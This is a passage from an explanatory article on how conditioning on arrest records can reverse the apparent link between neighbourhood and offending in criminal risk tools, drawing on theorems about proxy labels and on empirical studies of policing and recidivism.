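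Wright's method and the formula for holding the record fixed use only variances and covariances, so they do not require normal distributions. As long as the equations are linear, both give the correct sign for the neighbourhood coefficient in a linear regression that controls for the record, even if offending is highly skewed, with most people offending rarely and a few very often.

In Pearl's linear analysis, the association does not depend on the value at which the third variable is held fixed, so the sign reverses at the same point for people with no arrests and people with ten. This may not hold for real records. In the count example, the gap in expected offending between the two areas grew with the number of arrests. A regression averages such differences, so its sign may be wrong for people at one end of the scale.

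### Policing and neighbourhoods that change

The model uses the same α, β and γ in both periods, but *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* gives a reason to doubt that they stay the same. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) used data on 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24. For people born in the mid-1990s, a logistic regression overpredicted the chance of arrest by about 89%, and a model with many more predictors overpredicted it by 56%.

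A general fall in arrests was only part of the explanation, because the relationships between the predictors and arrest had also changed. Montana and colleagues therefore conclude that adjusting for the overall trend would not be enough. Their study compares generations, whereas the arrest model follows the same people over time. Because the outcome is arrest, the change could come from policing, offending or both. The study is still evidence against treating the model's parameters as constants.

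Changes in the parameters over time affect the two links differently. The link with future offending depends on how the police worked while the arrest record was building up, so a later change in α or γ does not alter it. A later change in β does alter it, making the link more positive if neighbourhood comes to matter more for offending and more negative if it comes to matter less.

The link with rearrest is no longer guaranteed to be positive. If β is 0 and the city spreads its patrols evenly after the record was made, the link turns negative too, because the person from the formerly heavily policed neighbourhood has lower expected offending and no extra exposure to arrest. With the other parameters at 0.4, this happens only when the later α falls below about 0.03, so the link stays positive unless policing becomes almost equal.

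People also move, whereas the model gives each person one neighbourhood for both periods. Suppose that the policing levels of a person's old and new neighbourhoods have a correlation of 0.5, and that moves have nothing to do with offending. The effect then depends on which address the analyst uses:

- With the current address, the link created by conditioning is about half as large, because the current neighbourhood says less about how the record arose. The threshold for future offending falls from 0.086 to 0.035, so relaxing the assumption pushes the sign towards positive.
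- With the address at the time of the arrests, the created link keeps its full size, but the real link is halved, because the person now lives under different influences. The threshold rises to about 0.20, which pushes the sign towards negative.

However, moves may well depend on offending. If people who offend more tend to end up in heavily policed places, for instance because landlords elsewhere reject them, the current address carries extra information about offending. This also makes a positive sign more likely.

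### Arrests that change what happens next

The model has no arrow from the arrest record to later offending or later arrests, although research suggests that an arrest affects both. Liberman, Kirk and Kim (2014), in *Labeling Effects of First Juvenile Arrests*, matched 43 young people in Chicago who had been arrested for the first time with 126 similar young people who had not. A first arrest raised the likelihood of later offending and later arrest. The effect on later arrest was substantially larger and largely independent of the effect on offending, which suggests that the authorities treat people differently after a first arrest.

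The sample is small, and matching can only account for measured characteristics. Motz, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Does contact with the justice system deter or promote future delinquency?*, reduced the second problem by comparing British twins with each other, which controls for whatever the twins share, including their upbringing and neighbourhood. Spending a night in jail, receiving a civil order for antisocial behaviour and having an official record all led to more delinquency. Earlier studies were divided, and they cite several that found a deterrent effect or no effect.

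If each past arrest raises or lowers later offending by the same amount for everyone, people with the same record are all affected equally. This effect cancels when we compare them, so the conditional covariance stays at −0.064. The same is true of an arrow from the record to later arrests.

The arrow from past arrests to later offending does change the comparison with the whole population. Suppose neighbourhood has no direct effect on offending (β = 0), but each standard deviation of past arrests adds 0.1 to later offending. Residents of heavily policed places have longer records, so in the whole population they offend more in the later period, and the covariance between neighbourhood and later offending is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Among people with the same record, the covariance is still −0.064, so the sign reverses even though β is 0. Part of the change comes from blocking the real effect that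 policing has on offending through the record, and the rest is collider bias. If arrests instead deter people, the population covariance is also negative, and the sign does not reverse when β is 0.

The cancellation fails if an arrest affects people more in one kind of neighbourhood than in another. If an arrest raises later offending more where policing is heavy, the link among people with long records shifts in the positive direction. If the police also watch people more closely after a first arrest, mainly in heavily policed areas, a long record in those areas is weaker evidence of offending, and the link shifts in the negative direction.

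The cancellation also fails when the analyst holds the record only roughly fixed, as many comparisons do by putting everyone with, say, three or more arrests in one group. Within that group, people from heavily policed places tend to have more arrests. Those extra arrests make the link between living in such a place and later offending more positive if arrests lead to more offending, and more negative if arrests deter it.

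## When leaving neighbourhood out improves a risk score

In the linear model, neighbourhood always helps to predict rearrest, because heavier policing goes with more future arrests even among people with the same record. Neighbourhood's link with future offending is weaker and can be negative. If a developer trains a tool on rearrest and adds neighbourhood as an input, the tool weights neighbourhood by its link with rearrest, but a judge weighing public safety needs the link with offending. Whether adding neighbourhood improves predictions of offending depends on how much the two links differ.

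### The case for using every input

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use the term "kitchen sink" approach for giving a model all the available data. Its defenders reason that more data cannot hurt, because helpful inputs improve the predictions and the model discards unhelpful ones. Nyarko describes the same reasoning in Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024).

The criminologist Richard Berk, who developed an algorithm to forecast crimes such as murder among people on parole in Philadelphia, holds this view without reservation. Irizarry, Peng and Leek (2012), who write a statistics blog, quote him as saying he would use "sun spots or shoe size" if he could. With enough predictors, he argues, the algorithm finds things that nobody would anticipate. In the Philadelphia data, which included neighbourhood, the offence a person was sentenced for did not help predict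 later violence, which surprised the city's parole officers. Age was far more informative.

*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (Manski, 2021) gives the view a formal basis. Manski, an economist, considers a doctor who can treat patients according to their risk given some known facts, or given those facts and one more. Using the extra fact can never lead to worse care on average, because the doctor can always ignore it, and it leads to better care whenever it changes the best treatment for some patients. Manski concludes that removing race from medical risk tools would harm patients of all races. An input need not cause the illness to be useful, since prediction requires only a statistical association. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) repeats the point in reply to critics who say that race is a social concept with no established causal link to disease.

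Manski's proof assumes that the doctor can accurately assess the risk of the illness itself, given the patient's characteristics. A court can only estimate the risk of rearrest, not of offending. *Predictably unequal* gives a separate, ethical reason not to apply the medical argument to courts. A patient deciding whether to take a statin benefits from an accurate prediction whether the risk is high or low, but a defendant always does better with a low score. This objection would hold even if courts could predict offending perfectly.

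### When errors in the label are harmless

Let Y be the outcome of interest (offending) and Y′ the proxy label (rearrest). Let X be the inputs a tool already has, such as past arrests, and Z the input under consideration, here neighbourhood. The simple model predicts Y′ from X, and the complex model predicts it from X and Z. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare them by mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome.

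Their Proposition 1 covers the case in which the proxy equals the truth plus noise:

```
If Y′ = Y + S, and S is independent of X and Z, then

error of complex model on Y  ≤  error of simple model on Y
```

Because the noise S is independent of the inputs, each model's prediction equals the best possible prediction of Y from its inputs plus the average of S. That constant adds the same amount to both models' errors. The model that uses X and Z is therefore at least as accurate as the one that uses X alone, since extra information cannot make the best prediction of Y worse.

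The kitchen-sink view can hold even if the noise is large and doesn't average zero. It would hold, for example, if clerks lost or duplicated arrest records at random. Its conclusion can also hold outside the proposition's exact conditions. Suppose everyone who reoffends has a 0.3 chance of rearrest, wherever they live, and nobody else is arrested. The noise then depends on offending, because only someone who reoffends can escape arrest for it. But the complex model's predictions are 0.3 times the right ones, and they still have a smaller error on offending than the simple model's.

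The argument fails when the size of the error depends on Z. Police miss more offences where patrols are rare, so the gap between rearrest and offending varies with neighbourhood, the input the developer is considering adding.

### Theorem 1 and Corollary 1

Theorem 1 covers any proxy, whatever its errors, provided that both labels have finite variance. Write Ŷ(X,Z) for the complex model's prediction and Ŷ(X) for the simple model's. Then:

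```
error of complex model on Y  −  error of simple model on Y

  =  { E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X,Z)] }  −  2 × E[Cov(Ŷ(X,Z), Y | X)]
```

E is the average over the population, and a vertical bar means "among people with the same". The part in curly brackets is how much adding Z reduces the error on the proxy, so it is never negative. The other part depends on whether, among people with the same X, those with higher complex scores actually offend more.

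The gain on the proxy enters this formula as added error on Y, because an extra input gives different scores to people whom the simple model would score alike. Those differences increase the error on Y unless they track real differences in offending closely enough to offset the error they add. If the proxy is the truth, the covariance equals the gain, and subtracting it twice makes the complex model's error lower by exactly that gain. Independent noise in the proxy gives the same result, so Proposition 1 also follows from the theorem.

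If the covariance between the complex score and offending is zero or negative, the simple model predicts offending with less error, unless the two models are identical.

Corollary 1 turns this into a test for a single input. It requires the complex prediction to be linear in Z, that is, some function of X plus a constant weight times Z, as it is when all the variables are jointly normal. Leaving out Z then improves predictions of the true outcome if

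```
E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] = 0,   or
E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] have opposite signs
```

For neighbourhood, the second condition is the sign reversal. With the other parameters at 0.4, it holds in the linear model when β, the effect of neighbourhood on offending, is below about 0.086. A developer can calculate the link between neighbourhood and rearrest from the data, but nobody observes offending, so the sign of its link with neighbourhood has to come from assumptions about how offences turn into arrests.

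### Less than half the covariance

The corollary gives a sufficient condition, and leaving neighbourhood out can help well beyond it. Suppose the complex model gives Z a weight of c. Its prediction then equals the simple model's prediction plus c times the amount by which a person's Z exceeds the average for people with the same X. The theorem's first part becomes c × E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] and its second part 2c × E[Cov(Y, Z | X)], so the difference in error is

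```
c × { E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] − 2 × E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] }
```

When neighbourhood (Z) has a positive weight in the score, dropping it reduces the error if its conditional covariance with offending is less than half its conditional covariance with rearrest.

Leaving neighbourhood out of a risk score is the same as giving it a weight of zero. This improves the score when the correct weight is closer to zero than to the weight the tool uses, which means it is less than half the tool's weight. Suppose a tool gives neighbourhood a weight of 10, when the correct weight for offending is 4. Including neighbourhood makes each prediction wrong by 6 for every unit of difference, and leaving it out makes it wrong by 4. If the correct weight were 7, the error would be 3 with neighbourhood and 7 without it, so the tool should include it.

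In the linear model with the other parameters at 0.4, a tool trained on rearrest predicts offending equally well with or without neighbourhood when β is about 0.376. At that value, among people with the same record, neighbourhood has a covariance of 0.174 with future offending and 0.348 with rearrest. For every β between 0.086 and 0.376, people from heavily policed places offend more than others with the same record, but the tool still predicts offending better without neighbourhood as an input.

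Zanger-Tishler and colleagues ran this comparison on simulated data. The complex model always had the smaller error on rearrest, but the simple model had the smaller error on offending when β was small. The table gives the root mean squared errors implied by their equations. Giving everyone the average score would produce an error of 1.

| β | Rearrest, record only | Rearrest, record and neighbourhood | Offending, record only | Offending, record and neighbourhood |
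|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.975 | 0.914 | 0.989 | 1.068 |
| 0.10 | 0.966 | 0.895 | 0.980 | 1.042 |
| 0.25 | 0.949 | 0.863 | 0.959 | 0.989 |
| 0.40 | 0.926 | 0.825 | 0.923 | 0.917 |
| 0.50 | 0.906 | 0.796 | 0.889 | 0.857 |

A developer would see only the first two columns, where the tool that uses neighbourhood looks better in every row. But in the first two rows, it predicts offending worse than a tool that gives everyone the same score.

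The balance point depends mostly on α, the effect of neighbourhood on arrests among people who offend equally. If α is 0.2, the balance point falls to about 0.17. If α is 0.6, leaving neighbourhood out helps at every value of β that the model allows. If α is 0, so that neighbourhood affects arrests only through offending, leaving it out never helps.

Squared error has another weakness: it compares predicted arrests with actual offending, which makes sense only if both are on the same scale. The linear model ensures this by measuring both in standard deviations, but in reality arrests are much rarer than offences. A tool that ranks people correctly could therefore have a large squared error just because its predictions are too low.

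If only the ranking matters, the better score is the one that correlates more strongly with offending. By that measure, the record-only tool does better until β reaches about 0.28, which is lower than the balance point of 0.376 but still more than three times the value at which the sign reverses. With β at 0, the record-only tool correctly ranks two randomly chosen people by future offending 55.1% of the time. Adding neighbourhood cuts this to 51.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

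Neighbourhood is still informative about offending. When β is 0, a tool trained on offending itself would give neighbourhood a negative weight, so a person from a heavily policed place would get a lower score than someone with the same record from a less policed one. Training on rearrest gives the weight the wrong sign. Using the correct weight would reduce the error only slightly, from 0.989 with the record alone to 0.985.

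### The felony cases

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then trained two models on real rearrests, using their 25,918 felony cases from one US county, all involving people recorded as Black or non-Hispanic white. The simple model used a person's age and number of past arrests. The complex model also used whether the arrest took place in a "high policing" area, which they defined as a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests.

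They had no data on real offending, so they simulated it. Each person committed a future offence with a probability given by

```
log odds of a future offence  =  −1  −  age/100  +  (past arrests)/2  +  ρ × Z
```

Z is 1 for an arrest in a high-policing area and 0 otherwise. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues chose the first three numbers to approximate a regression of real rearrests on age and past arrests, and they varied ρ (rho) from −2 to 2. A ρ of −1 offsets the effect of two past arrests. For a 30-year-old with one past arrest outside a high-policing area, the formula gives a 31% chance of offending. If that arrest was in a high-policing area, the chance is 14% when ρ is −1 and 55% when ρ is 1.

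They compared the models by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person who went on to offend higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. The simple model had the higher AUC when ρ was negative, and the complex model did when ρ was sufficiently positive.

The result does not show whether the sign reverses in that county. The disputed quantity is ρ, the link between neighbourhood and offending among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests, and the researchers assumed its value. The study shows what would follow from a reversal, given a realistic mix of ages, records and rearrests. The simulation does not generate past offending, so conditioning on the record cannot create a negative link, and the link is negative only where the researchers set ρ below zero.

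The design also differs from the arrest model in two ways. First, it uses the same ρ for people with no past arrests and people with ten, whereas the gap in the count example grew with the number of past arrests. Second, a district can have many arrests because its residents and visitors offend a lot, as well as because of heavier policing. An indicator that mixes the two would tend to have a higher ρ than a measure of policing intensity alone.

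### Health care, where the true outcome is known

Health care allows a test with less guesswork. Hospitals use risk tools to choose patients with complex needs for extra care, and developers often train these tools to predict future medical costs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that one commercial tool trained this way was less likely to enrol Black patients than equally sick white patients, because white patients had easier access to care and incurred higher costs. Unlike the court data, the data that Obermeyer's team released include a direct measure of need, namely whether the patient had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

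Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future costs. The complex model used all 150 available predictors, covering demographics, current health and past medical spending. The simple model used only the 128 that described current health. They then compared the models in hypothetical programmes of different sizes, each enrolling the patients with the highest scores. At every size, programmes using the simple model enrolled more patients with high needs and more Black patients.

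The simple model did better here on a measured outcome, and the comparison did not rely on an assumed ρ. However, the released data are synthetic, to protect patients' privacy. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note that the software that generated them was designed to preserve the relationships between variables in the original records. The measure of need is also imperfect, because a disease appears in the data only after a doctor diagnoses it, and patients with poor access to care see doctors less often.

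The health study is only a loose parallel to the arrest case. The simple model in the felony study kept the history of the proxy (past arrests) and dropped neighbourhood, while the one in the health study dropped the history of the proxy (past costs) along with race, sex and age. Past costs predict future costs partly because access to care persists, so dropping them can help even without collider bias. The health study is good evidence for the theorem but weaker evidence that neighbourhood in particular should be left out. It also removed all 22 predictors together, so it does not isolate the effect of any one.

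*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* reports a related concern in emergency departments, where including race changed the models' predictions and may have led them to underestimate some groups' chances of admission. The researchers suggest that race may be more useful for checking a model's fairness than as an input.

### When rearrest is the right target

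One reply to the theorem is that some users want to predict rearrest itself. A jail planning its beds needs to know how many people the police will bring in, whether a high number comes from offending or from patrols. For that purpose rearrest is the true label, so the proxy has no error and neighbourhood belongs in the model.

Rearrest is harder to defend as the target when a judge decides whether to detain someone. Detention is usually justified by the danger a person poses to others, and living where the police patrol often does not make a person more dangerous. Rearrest, unlike offending, can be observed, and a court arguably should rely on what it can check. That is a reason to train on rearrest for want of anything better, but it does not show that predicting rearrest more accurately means predicting danger more accurately.

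In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), Cofone and Khern-am-nuai make a similar argument about fairness constraints, which are rules that require a tool's predictions to meet some standard of equal treatment between groups. Critics object that these constraints reduce accuracy and so put the public at risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the critics have measured accuracy in predicting rearrest, so any loss they find need not be a loss of accuracy in predicting reoffending. Their own analysis uses data on COMPAS, a widely used commercial risk tool.

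Theorem 1 supports the "need not". To establish the stronger claim that a constraint improves predictions of offending, we would need to know the covariance between the discarded information and offending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai state that no reliable figures exist on who commits crimes, as opposed to who gets arrested, so COMPAS data alone cannot show whether the stronger claim is true.

If neighbourhood does affect offending, leaving it out makes a tool less accurate. In the last row of the table, where neighbourhood accounts for a quarter of the variation in offending, adding it cuts the error in predicting offending from 0.889 to 0.857. Finding out which row describes a real city requires estimating α and β from data.

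### Changing the inputs or changing the label

Manski quotes the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, by Obermeyer and colleagues, which recommends a different remedy. They write that developers may want a tool to use race and zip code if it predicts the right target. But a tool that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs, so they advise developers to "focus on the target variable the algorithm is predicting". Zanger-Tishler and colleagues agree that a better label is the most direct solution, but their theorem shows that when none exists, the choice of inputs still affects how far the predictions are from the truth.

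They recommend collecting the true label for at least a small part of the population and using it to test which inputs help, even if the sample is too small to train a model. If developers can't do that, they can simulate the true label under a range of plausible assumptions, as in the felony study. They should be especially wary of inputs with no obvious bearing on the risk, which often add little accuracy in predicting the true outcome.

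Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026) point out in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that the 2024 paper, which Goel also worked on, gives no method for choosing which features to remove, leaving much to the developer's judgment. They propose starting from a list of factors that experts consider relevant and using only those.

The researchers tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme, treating the admissions officers' scores as the truth. They then made a biased proxy by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of up to 2.5 points each, on a scale from 4 to 20. One model used a general-purpose language model's numerical summaries of the application text. An applicant's gender could be predicted from these summaries almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%. A second model used 396 measures that the officers considered important, and a third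 used both.

The models that used the text summaries, alone or with the 396 measures, predicted the biased scores best, but the model that used only the officers' measures predicted the true scores best. Islev and colleagues explain this with Theorem 1. If the officers' measures contain everything that determines the true score, the text summaries give no further information about it among applicants with the same measures. The covariance in the theorem is then zero, and the summaries can only add error.

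This method suits admissions because the officers who listed the relevant measures also set the scores. The nearest equivalent for arrests would be a list of inputs that determine offending, but the arrest record would not fit cleanly on it because it also reflects policing intensity. In the linear model with β at 0, a tool that uses only the record gives it a weight of 0.224, but the right weight for predicting offending from the record is 0.160. Dropping neighbourhood removes one source of error but does not correct this weight. Islev and colleagues found a similar limit in their own data. When they simulated a bias in favour of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, the quality of the admitted class fell as the bias grew, because the officers' measures included the subject of study.

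A developer could instead train a tool with neighbourhood and then score everyone as if they lived in an average one. This keeps the weight on the record from picking up the effect of policing, which helps when the tool has many inputs. In the linear model, where the record is the only other input, the ranking is the same as the record-only tool's, because people with longer records still get higher scores. The weight on the record also shrinks to 0.076, which is too small, and the error on offending is slightly larger than with the record-only tool (0.991 against 0.989). Islev and colleagues tested a version of this method for gender and found that it admitted fewer women and a weaker class than the model built on the officers' measures.

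*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds increasing amounts of label bias to several datasets and measures the resulting unfairness between groups. It uses "proxies" for inputs that reveal which group a person belongs to, not for proxy labels. Label bias caused more unfairness where the inputs revealed group membership more clearly, and removing such inputs could reduce it. In the COMPAS data, though, the inputs revealed little about group membership, and even the maximum label bias made no significant difference. Dropping inputs from such a dataset would therefore do little to reduce unfairness, but adding neighbourhood could increase it.

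*Predictive Power at What Cost?* (Jabri, 2019) provides evidence that leaving neighbourhood out improves a risk score, using pretrial cases in Broward County, Florida, between 2013 and 2016. Adding data on defendants' neighbourhoods improved predictive power only negligibly, even on recorded outcomes, the measure most favourable to the kitchen-sink approach of including every available predictor. The added data also substantially widened the gaps in risk scores and false positive rates between racial groups and between richer and poorer defendants.

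## Measured links from neighbourhood to arrest and to offending

The link between neighbourhood and future offending reverses sign when neighbourhood has a strong effect on arrest but a weak effect on offending. In the linear model with the other parameters at 0.4, the link is negative only if β, the effect on offending, is below about 0.086. Researchers have estimated both effects, though rarely in the same study, and the estimates depend heavily on the type of offence.

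The size of the bias also depends on how common arrests are. The count example used the chance of arrest per offence, which is hard to measure, but we can rewrite its formula using the average number of arrests per resident:

```
expected offending  =  average offending in the area
                       × (shape + person's arrests) ÷ (shape + average arrests per resident)
```

Suppose two areas have the same distribution of offending. In the example, the shape was 1 and residents averaged one arrest in the lightly policed area and three in the heavily policed area. The last bracket was therefore 2 in the first area and 4 in the second, so of two people with the same record, the one from the heavily policed area was expected to offend half as often. If residents instead averaged 0.05 and 0.15 arrests, policing would be just as unequal, but the gap would be only about 9%. Unequal policing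 therefore distorts these comparisons most where arrests are frequent.

### Drug selling and speeding

People rarely call the police about a drug sale or a speeding car, so the police mostly learn of these offences by looking for them, and the number they find depends on where they look.

Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst (2006), in *Race, Drugs, and Policing*, studied arrests for delivering drugs in Seattle, where 64% of the people arrested were Black. They traced the disparity to the police's focus on crack, priority on outdoor drug markets, and concentration of officers in racially mixed areas. The last of these is an effect of neighbourhood on arrest. They concluded that the available evidence did not support crime rates or community complaints as the reason for these practices. Beckett (2008), in *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle*, a report for two legal advocacy groups, found that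 the city's Black drug arrest rate in 2006 was more than 13 times the white rate, and more than 21 times the white rate for selling serious drugs.

Engel, Smith and Cullen (2012), in *Race, Place, and Drug Enforcement*, re-examined the role of complaints and crime rates in two Seattle drug markets. That role matters more for β than for α. If the police go where residents complain, a person selling drugs there still runs a higher risk of arrest. But if complaints follow drug selling, more people in those places may be sellers, which works against a reversal. The Seattle ratios compare racial groups rather than neighbourhoods, and we cannot tell from arrest figures how many sales the police missed.

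Researchers can measure speeding without relying on police records. Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, used second-by-second records of vehicles' speed and location from about 25 million trips in ten American cities. For each police beat (the area that a patrol covers), they calculated the share of driving time spent at least 15 kilometres an hour over the limit and compared it with police records of nearly 800,000 speeding stops.

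Speeding was almost unrelated to the share of non-white residents in a beat, with a correlation of 0.04. Enforcement was related to that share, but the direction varied by city. In Mesa, Arizona, after adjustment for driving behaviour, the model implies about three times as many stops in a beat where 75% of residents are non-white as in one where 25% are. In Houston it implies about 45% fewer. The average across the ten cities was about 20% more. Cai and colleagues attribute the variation partly to how narrowly the police focus their stops. Areas housing a tenth of a city's residents had between 56% and 76% of its speeding stops.

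A driver's record of speeding stops is close to a textbook collider, because the neighbourhood affects the record but hardly affects the speeding. In Mesa, a driver from a mostly non-white beat has probably sped less than a driver with the same record from another beat, whereas in Houston that driver has probably sped more.

The difference may still be small. Mesa's police recorded about 25,000 speeding stops in a city of about 457,000 people, or 0.055 per resident. If residents of two beats averaged 0.03 and 0.09 stops, the formula gives a gap of about 6% with a shape parameter of 1. With a shape parameter of 0.2, meaning a few drivers do most of the speeding, the gap is about 21%.

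The study is a limited guide to arrest records because a speeding stop is not an arrest and the drivers who supplied data may not be typical, although Cai and colleagues scaled their estimates to each beat's population. They also looked at all traffic stops, including those for faults such as broken tail lights. Beats with more non-white residents had more of these stops in every city, but they had no measure of how common the faults were.

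### Violent crime

Police officers rarely witness assaults and usually need a victim or bystander to report them and help identify the attacker. Officers also have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for violence, so some researchers treat violent arrests as the least biased label available for risk tools.

In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested that view on almost 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The table shows the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

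| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

The police arrested white offenders more often than Black offenders for every type of offence, and much of the gap came from where the offences happened. Simple assaults led to an arrest 26% of the time in Memphis and 54% of the time in and around Nashville. Black people made up 89% of recorded offenders in Memphis and 57% in the Nashville area. Within each area, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Detroit's arrest rate for simple assault was 20%, compared with 43% in the rest of Michigan.

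Police agencies with a larger share of Black offenders tended to have lower arrest rates (a correlation of −0.29), although they had slightly more officers per resident, but not more per incident. The number of officers is therefore a poor measure of policing intensity. Memphis is lightly policed for assault because so few assaults there lead to arrest, and collider bias runs in the opposite direction from the usual account.

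Suppose residents of both Memphis and Nashville commit an average of one simple assault every five years, with a shape parameter of 1. For a person with two arrests in five years, the formula then gives an expected 2.4 assaults every five years in Memphis and 1.9 in Nashville. If people in Memphis also commit more assaults on average, comparing people with equal records exaggerates the real difference instead of reversing it.

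Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates. The police may put less effort into less serious violence when the victims are Black, or residents may be less willing to help the police after years of over-policing and discrimination. If the second explanation is right, a neighbourhood could be heavily policed for drugs and, partly as a result, lightly policed for assault. A person's total arrest count would then combine offences with biases in opposite directions.

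The 16 states may not represent the country, and some agencies may leave out incidents that did not lead to arrest. Unreported crimes are also missing, so the true arrest rates are probably lower. In the researchers' regressions of arrest on the features of each crime, the estimated effect of the offender's race changed size, and sometimes sign, depending on which incidents were included. The differences between cities are large enough that these problems are unlikely to explain all of them, but an adjusted estimate of the effect of race deserves little weight.

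Differences in offending may also be larger for violence. Gase et al. cite studies based on police records and self-reports that support racial differences in offending, particularly in violent behaviour. Sampson and Lauritsen, in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Crime and Criminal Justice*, describe the racial differences in violent offending as long-standing, and add that the drug war of the 1980s and 1990s worsened the over-representation of Black people in prison. These findings compare racial groups, so they are relevant to neighbourhoods only to the extent that American cities are segregated.

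### Arrests among people who report the same offending

Some surveys ask people about both their offences and their arrests, so researchers can estimate the effect of place on arrest more directly. Houlihan's *Perpetuating Disadvantage* (2024) uses almost 47,000 interviews from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, a long-running American survey, conducted when respondents were aged 12 to 23. It estimates the odds of at least one arrest since the previous interview, given the respondent's own account of assaults, thefts, vandalism, drug selling and other offences.

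Black respondents had 66% higher odds of arrest than white respondents who reported the same level of offending. Controlling also for school enrolment, antisocial friends, repeated grades and school suspensions reduced the difference to 16%. Adding controls for family background reduced it to 6%, which was no longer statistically significant. Some of these controls, especially suspensions, may reflect unequal treatment, so the smaller figures could understate the difference.

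The only neighbourhood measure in this analysis is type of area. Compared with respondents elsewhere in metropolitan areas, those in central cities had 16% higher odds of arrest and those outside metropolitan areas had 43% higher odds. The second figure does not fit the assumption that arrest is most likely in the inner city. Houlihan suggests that rural policing may be more effective, or that the survey's categories are too crude.

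The central-city difference would produce little collider bias. If about 6% of suburban respondents were arrested in each of six survey rounds, they averaged roughly 0.36 arrests per person, compared with 0.41 in the central city. Under the formula with a shape of 1, expected offending is about 4% lower for a central-city resident than for a suburban one with the same record. The gap would disappear if each central-city resident offended only about 5% more.

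But a central city contains both quiet streets and heavily patrolled ones, so the relevant contrast could be much larger. If residents of the most heavily policed blocks averaged three times as many arrests for the same offending (1.08 instead of 0.36), the gap would be about 35%.

Neil and MacDonald (2022), in *Where Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Policing Come From*, confirm that citywide averages hide large differences between neighbourhoods. In six American cities, arrests clustered in a few census block groups, and mostly in the same ones from year to year. That stability supports the linear model's assumption that neighbourhood affects arrests similarly in both periods. But the clusters were also strongly related to crime hotspots. If the police go where crime is, and the people offending there live nearby, β is positive and a reversal is less likely. The evidence is harder to interpret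 for drug offences, because recorded crime depends partly on police activity.

A finding from Chicago also counts against the idea that people face new charges mainly because the police watch them more closely. The Chicago Fed's *To Reduce Recidivism Among People with Past Offenses* (2022) summarises a study of 70,581 felony cases filed between 1990 and 2007. People under parole supervision were more likely to return to prison, but only because they had broken the conditions of their release. The study found no evidence that supervision made a new felony charge more likely. However, it tested parole supervision rather than street patrols, and a felony charge is more serious than most arrests for drugs or disorder.

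### Whether place changes offending

People who move differ from people who stay, so simply comparing the two groups gives little evidence about the effect of place. The more convincing studies use moves that people did not freely choose, or neighbourhood changes unrelated to the person.

In 2005, Hurricane Katrina destroyed much of New Orleans and prevented many released prisoners from going home. Kirk, in *A Natural Experiment on Residential Change and Recidivism*, used the disaster to test whether moving away reduces reoffending. According to *The impact of residential change and housing stability on recidivism*, people who moved away from their former parish (Louisiana's equivalent of a county) were 15 percentage points less likely to return to prison. Kirk later studied how the number of people on parole living near one another affects recidivism. According to Pacific Standard's *Start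 Sending Parolees to New Neighborhoods*, 200 extra people on parole in a community of 200,000 would raise a one-year recidivism rate of 20% to 22.2%.

If movers and stayers are equal in number, the 15-point difference corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.15 between place and return to prison. In the linear model, with the other parameters at 0.4, a β of 0.15 is above the 0.086 at which the sign reverses but below the 0.376 at which neighbourhood becomes worth adding to a tool trained on rearrest. This comparison is rough because the study compared old and new homes, not heavy and light policing. Return to prison also depends on how strictly local officers enforce parole, as the Chicago study showed.

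Billings and Schnepel (2017), in *Hanging Out with the Usual Suspects*, come closer to separating offending from policing. They studied 14,696 releases from jail or prison in Charlotte, North Carolina, between 2000 and 2009. For each release, they counted the people with criminal records from the same neighbourhood who happened to be locked up at the time. Having one fewer peer of the same age, race and sex in the neighbourhood lowered the chance of arrest within a year by 2.4 percentage points, about 5% of the average rate. If a former partner in crime was absent, the chance fell by 12 percentage points. The estimates did not change when they controlled for local police enforcement, which suggests that peers influence offending and not just the risk of getting caught.

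Surveys of young people give more mixed results. *The impact of residential change and housing stability on recidivism* describes a Chicago study in which adolescents who moved to another neighbourhood within the city became more violent, while those who left the city became less so. Moving to Opportunity, a federal programme of the 1990s, offered poor families help moving to better-off areas. The Marshall Project's *You Can't Go Home Again* (2015) reports that sons of these families were more likely in the long run to be arrested and use drugs than boys whose families had not received the offer. Different policing in the new neighbourhoods might explain the arrests but not the drug use. The article suggests that the effect of a move may depend on its timing.

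Together, the studies of released prisoners suggest that place has a modest effect on offending, large enough to prevent a reversal in some settings. They are weaker evidence about people with short records or none, because the people in the Charlotte study had 5.6 prior arrests on average and released prisoners may respond to their surroundings differently from other people.

### The missing comparison

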